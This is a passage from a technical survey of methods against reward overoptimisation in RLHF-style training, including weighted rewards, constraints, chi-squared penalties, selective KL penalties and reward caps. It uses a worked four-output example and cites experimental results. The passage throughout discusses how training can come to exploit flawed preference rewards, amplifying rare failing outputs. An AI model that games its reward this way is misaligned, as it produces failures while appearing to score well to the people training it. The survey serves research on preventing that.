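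With w = 0.5, D still has the highest total, so success falls towards zero as s grows. The same happens whenever a failing output's preference reward is more than w points above that of every successful output. With w = 1, D ties with A, so the odds of D to A stay at their reference value of 1 to 15 for any s. To choose w, developers need to know the largest such gap, but the failing output that produces it may be too rare to appear in their samples.

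In GRPO, a very large w weakens the preference reward when only some outputs succeed, and it doesn't solve the problem when all of them fail. GRPO subtracts the average reward of each prompt's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. If half the outputs succeed, that standard deviation is about w/2, so with w = 20 a one-point difference in preference reward shrinks to 0.1. If all the outputs fail, the task term is the same for each and cancels, so training reinforces the failure with the highest preference reward. At a 10% success rate, 43% of groups of eight contain only failures.

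The gate never rewards a failure for its style, but its effect depends on the zero point of the preference reward, which the labels don't determine. Subtracting 2 from every score doesn't change the policy tilted by the preference reward. Under the gate, though, A would then earn 0 and B would earn −1, while failures would still earn 0, so success at s = 3 would fall from 99.7% to 44%. Rescaling the preference reward to between 0 and 1 before applying the gate prevents this. A gate also provides no training signal on prompts where every sampled output fails.

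The constraint turns out to be a weighted sum whose weight, μ, depends on the floor:

μ = max( 0, (1/s) · log( odds of success at the floor / odds of success under π_s ) )

This is the same calculation as for the agreement penalty in the last section. A floor of 60% needs μ = 0.22 and a floor of 90% needs μ = 0.81. In a real run, the code raises μ when measured success is below the floor and lowers it when success is above. Developers only have to choose the floor, but it limits how often the policy fails without limiting which kind of failure occurs. With a floor of 60%, success is the same as before training, but almost all failures are now D instead of C. If D is the more harmful mistake, it needs its own constraint.

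All three methods need a reliable check on every training output. A weak check gives the model another reward to exploit, as the two simple tests did in Wen and colleagues' programming run.

Published comparisons of mixed rewards are scarce. DeepSeek-R1 combined rule-based and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of its final stage. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested a weighted sum of rewards on an image generator that had to render requested text legibly. The sum gave a weight of 0.8 to a text-recognition score and 0.1 each to learned scores for aesthetic quality and human preference. Without a KL penalty, this mixture improved text recognition markedly more slowly than the paper's own method, which optimised the text score alone. The comparison plots only the text score during training, so it shows how much mixing slowed that score's improvement but not whether it made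 the images better.

### Early work on constrained training

Researchers in this literature first used constraints to stop optimising a reward before it becomes misleading. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured word overlap between the generated reply and the real one, and the other measured whether both had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality metrics as a stand-in for the task reward.

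Optimising either reward alone first raised the evaluation score and then lowered it. The proxy point is the reward value at which the score peaked. The two rewards were correlated, so the best value for each changed when both were considered together.

They then reversed the usual roles of reward and penalty by minimising the KL divergence from the starting model, subject to each reward reaching its proxy point. Each reward had a multiplier that grew while the reward was below that point and shrank afterwards. In the most successful version, the multiplier could become negative, which pushed the reward back down if it overshot.

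This version and one that treated the targets as minimums both beat PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues used as many preliminary runs to choose those weights as to find the proxy points. The advantage lasted when they trained three times as long. A third version, which maximised the rewards but kept them below their targets, did less well, apparently because training was unstable.

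Setting the targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. The method is less fragile than this suggests, because 10% of the intent target is about 0.05, and the intent score moved by only about 0.1 over all of training. Still, finding the targets requires task evaluations, which Moskovitz and colleagues list as a weakness. Searching for the targets during training can reduce the number of runs, but it doesn't remove the need for evaluations.

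*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same method with a single learned reward model. With one reward, the policy with the smallest KL divergence for a given average reward is the tilted policy, so setting a target is another way of choosing β. The constraints add something new only when there are several rewards to balance.

### Chi-squared regularisation

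The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − 1

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of an output's probabilities under the fine-tuned and reference models, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. The difference is small for common outputs and very large for rare ones. The table gives both divergences when one output becomes more likely and the probabilities of the others shrink in proportion.

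| Change in one output's probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 90% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% → 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 0.01% → 10% | 0.60 | 99.8 |
| 0.0001% → 10% | 1.06 | 9,999.8 |

The first two changes have the same KL divergence, although the second makes a rare output a hundred times more common.

The optimal policy also has a different shape. If training maximises E[r] − χ²/(2k), where a larger k means a weaker penalty, the solution is

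π(y) = π_ref(y) · ( 1 + k · ( r(y) − E_ref[r] ) )

for as long as none of these probabilities is negative. At larger k, the lowest-scoring outputs get a probability of exactly zero. The probability ratio grows in a straight line with the preference reward, not exponentially, and averaging t over this policy gives

E_π[t] = E_ref[t] + k · Cov_ref(t, r)

In this range, the covariance under the reference policy determines the entire change in task success, and the change can't reverse direction partway. Under the KL penalty, that covariance gave only the initial slope, and extending the slope overestimated success in the four-output example. With a chi-squared penalty and k = 1, success in the same example reaches the predicted 92%.

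A fairer comparison holds the mean preference reward equal:

| Mean preference reward | Success, KL penalty | Success, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 80% | 91% |
| 1.19 | 69% | 81% |
| 1.54 | 44% | 46% |

Chi-squared regularisation helps most when optimisation is moderate. Once k is large enough to remove B and C, A and D remain, and at k = 50 only D remains. The penalty also suppresses rare outputs that are good. If D had been an unusually elegant correct answer, the policy would have learned it more slowly.

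#### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on the change in task reward. Let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, which must be positive. For any policy that produces only outputs the reference policy can produce,

gain in t / SD(t) ≥ (1/ρ) · ( gain in r / SD(r) − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) )

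where both standard deviations are under the reference policy. To see why, put both rewards on a scale with standard deviation 1. The preference reward is then ρ times the task reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the task. The average of any quantity with standard deviation 1 can change by at most √χ², so the remainder can explain only a limited part of the gain in preference reward. The task reward must account for the rest.

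In the four-output example, ρ is 0.76. At k = 1, the bound guarantees that success rises by at least 0.20, and the actual rise is 0.32. For the policy tilted with s = 3 under the KL penalty, the bound is −0.47, so it does not guarantee a rise, and success falls by 0.16.

The bound suggests subtracting λ · √χ² from the preference reward, with λ = SD(r) · √(1 − ρ²). λ is 0.87 standard deviations when the correlation ρ is 0.5, and 0.44 when ρ is 0.9. To set λ, developers need enough task labels on reference outputs to estimate ρ, but they need no task labels during training. As with the covariance, a correlation pooled over prompts can be misleading.

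The guarantee is useful only near the reference policy, because χ² is at least exp(KL) − 1. At the 9 nats that Monteiro Paes and colleagues considered, χ² is at least 8,100. With a correlation of 0.76, the preference reward would have to rise by more than 58 standard deviations for the bound to be positive. The same exponential growth makes χ² hard to estimate for long outputs, because a few sampled outputs with very large ratios dominate the average.

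Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties on a language model and on three simulated control problems. For the language model, a large reward model supplied the task reward and a smaller one the preference reward. In the control problems, a designed proxy served as the preference reward, such as average traffic speed as a proxy for commuting time. In these problems, they also tried penalising divergence in the situations the two policies reach, not only in the actions they choose in each situation.

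| Median task reward | Language model | Glucose control (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| KL, actions only | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 |
| Chi-squared, actions only | 16.94 | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 |
| KL, situations and actions | – | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 |
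| Chi-squared, situations and actions | – | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |

For the language model, chi-squared's advantage was 0.13, smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27 across random seeds. The standard deviation for chi-squared was 0.07. Each figure comes from the best of several penalty weights, so the table doesn't show how well the theoretical λ would have worked, though chi-squared gave good results over a wider range of weights.

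Whether the penalty applied to actions or situations mattered more in glucose control. Slightly smaller insulin doses barely change the distribution of actions, but their effects accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. The distinction disappears for a chatbot that writes a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

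#### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the chi-squared divergence to correct errors caused by too little preference data. It starts from the coverage measure C defined earlier, which equals 1 + χ². If a reward model has mean squared error MSE under the reference policy, its average error under another policy is at most √(C · MSE). In the earlier model with 1% bad outputs, the MSE is 0.04. When half the outputs are bad, C is 25.25, so the limit is 1.005, and the actual average error is 1. A penalty on χ² therefore directly limits how much the average preference reward can differ from the average task reward.

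The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO. DPO's implicit reward is β · log z, where z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). Adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty changes this to β · (z + log z). For an output to become 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, its implicit reward must rise by 4.6β in DPO but by 103.6β in χPO. The logarithm remains because it keeps every probability above zero.

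Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to do nearly as well as a given policy depends on that policy's own C. In earlier theory for PPO and DPO, which assumed a simplified setting, the number depended on the largest C of any policy under consideration. The reference policy has C = 1, so the result implies that χPO will never do much worse than the reference policy, given enough data.

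The proof assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward behind those choices is the one that matters. Like the pessimistic rewards in the last section, it addresses gaps in the labels but not the problem of raters who prefer something other than task success. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind without the Bradley–Terry assumption.

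### Penalising only doubtful outputs

A uniform penalty also slows learning on outputs that the reward model scores correctly. GARDO, He and colleagues' method for image generators, applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch that it outscores on the training reward, minus the average share that it outscores on two auxiliary reward models. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the training reward, but only 40% and 30% on the other two, has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60.

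GARDO also replaces the reference policy with the current one whenever their divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 updates if it hasn't. Its third component multiplies the advantage of an above-average image by its distance from the most similar image for the same prompt, so training reinforces good images more strongly when they are unusual.

The main experiments reverse the roles of the two rewards. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on checkable scores for either legible text or composition, which includes the number and position of objects. They then used learned preference scores to look for damage. The table gives two of these, PickScore and HPSv3, but omits the aesthetic and ImageReward scores because GARDO uses both as its auxiliary models.

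| Training score and method | Updates | Training score | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: starting model | 0 | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| Text: no penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 |
| Text: KL on every image | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 |
| Text: GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 |
| Composition: starting model | 0 | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| Composition: no penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 |
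| Composition: KL on every image | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
| Composition: GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

GARDO came within 0.01 of the unpenalised training scores and avoided most of the damage to the preference scores. The ordinary KL penalty preserved the preference scores even better but gave lower training scores. Part of GARDO's result came from its diversity component, without which HPSv3 was 9.22 on the text task and 8.61 on composition.

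The lighter penalty also helped the model learn behaviour that the starting model lacked. He and colleagues trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked them to draw ten. The starting model succeeded 1% of the time. A model trained with a strong uniform penalty succeeded 9% of the time, one trained without a penalty 28%, and one trained with GARDO 38%.

Another experiment did optimise a learned preference score, HPSv2, on the 12-billion-parameter model Flux.1-dev. GARDO again learned faster than training with a uniform penalty and did better on other preference scores. This experiment is closer to ordinary RLHF, but the model still generates images.

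Selective penalties reduce the training reward only slightly, but they require auxiliary models whose errors differ from those of the training reward. If all three models overrate images with the same fault, the uncertainty is low and those images are not penalised. Replacing the reference policy has a separate risk, because the tilts from successive stages add up and the policy can drift far from the original model.

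Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, guard against that drift by keeping a permanent penalty towards the original model alongside a slowly moving reference. They multiply the permanent penalty by each image's score, scaled to between 0 and 1, so low-scoring images can change freely while high-scoring ones, where exploitation is more likely, stay closer to the original model. This needs no auxiliary models.

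On the composition task, their method scored 0.93, with a PickScore of 22.48. Flow-GRPO, an image version of GRPO, had scored 0.95, with a PickScore of 22.37, using an ordinary KL penalty. A uniform penalty can therefore produce a similar final result, which suggests that the newer methods mainly speed up training. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found in their own tests that a larger fixed penalty slowed training but usually gave better-looking images.

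Some overoptimisation in image models may simply be caused by faulty clipping. PPO and GRPO limit each update by clipping the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities. Wang, Liang and colleagues show in *GRPO-Guard* (2025) that this ratio is typically below 1 in these models, so increases in probability rarely reach the upper limit. Correcting this kept image quality stable at training scores where it was falling under Flow-GRPO, without a heavy KL penalty. Developers should check that clipping works before they add a more complex penalty.

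### Capping or reshaping the reward

A cap replaces the preference reward with min(r, c), so scores above c add no further reward. Outputs that reach the cap keep their reference odds relative to each other at any s, so a rare exploit can't become more likely than a common good output that also reaches the cap. With a cap of 1 in the four-output example, D and A get the same reward, and success at s = 3 is 94% instead of 44%. The mean preference reward, measured without the cap, falls from 1.54 to 1.01. These results nearly match those of the weighted sum with w = 1, but the cap needs no task check during training.

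The result depends heavily on where the cap is set. With a cap of 1.5, D still scores half a point more than A, so success at s = 3 is only 78% and still falls to zero as s grows. Developers therefore need to know the score above which a higher preference reward no longer indicates better work. Moskovitz and colleagues' proxy points are related but apply to the average reward, and a policy can reach an average target by mixing mediocre outputs with a few extreme ones.

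A cap also limits how common any output can become. The tilted policy multiplies an output's reference probability by at most exp( s · (c − E_ref[r]) ). If the cap is 2 points above the average score and s is 3, an output with a reference probability of one in a million can't exceed about 0.04%. The cap also keeps Z(s) finite when the reward error has a heavy tail.

A smooth alternative is to train on σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of an ordinary output for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that a rater would prefer the new output to the ordinary one. With r₀ = 0, outputs A to D score 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.88. If s increases to 13 so that A's advantage over B has the same effect as before, success is 69%, compared with 44% for the original reward. But D still has the highest score, so stronger optimisation eventually selects it. Any reshaping that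 preserves the order of the scores only postpones this failure and has no effect on best-of-n sampling.

Capping and reshaping discard the same information about good outputs as about bad ones. If the best outputs deserve their high scores, training then favours them less strongly. A pessimistic reward model is meant to lower only the scores that the labels don't support, while a cap limits every high score.

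Two details can undo the benefit. First, preference scores have an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so a single cap could bind on every output for one prompt and on none for another. Developers should subtract the average score of several reference outputs for the same prompt before applying the cap. Second, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which stretches small differences between compressed scores back to their usual size. When He and colleagues removed the division from an unpenalised run on the text task, the text score fell from 0.93 to 0.92 and HPSv3 rose from 8.11 to 8.32, still well below the starting model's 9.70.
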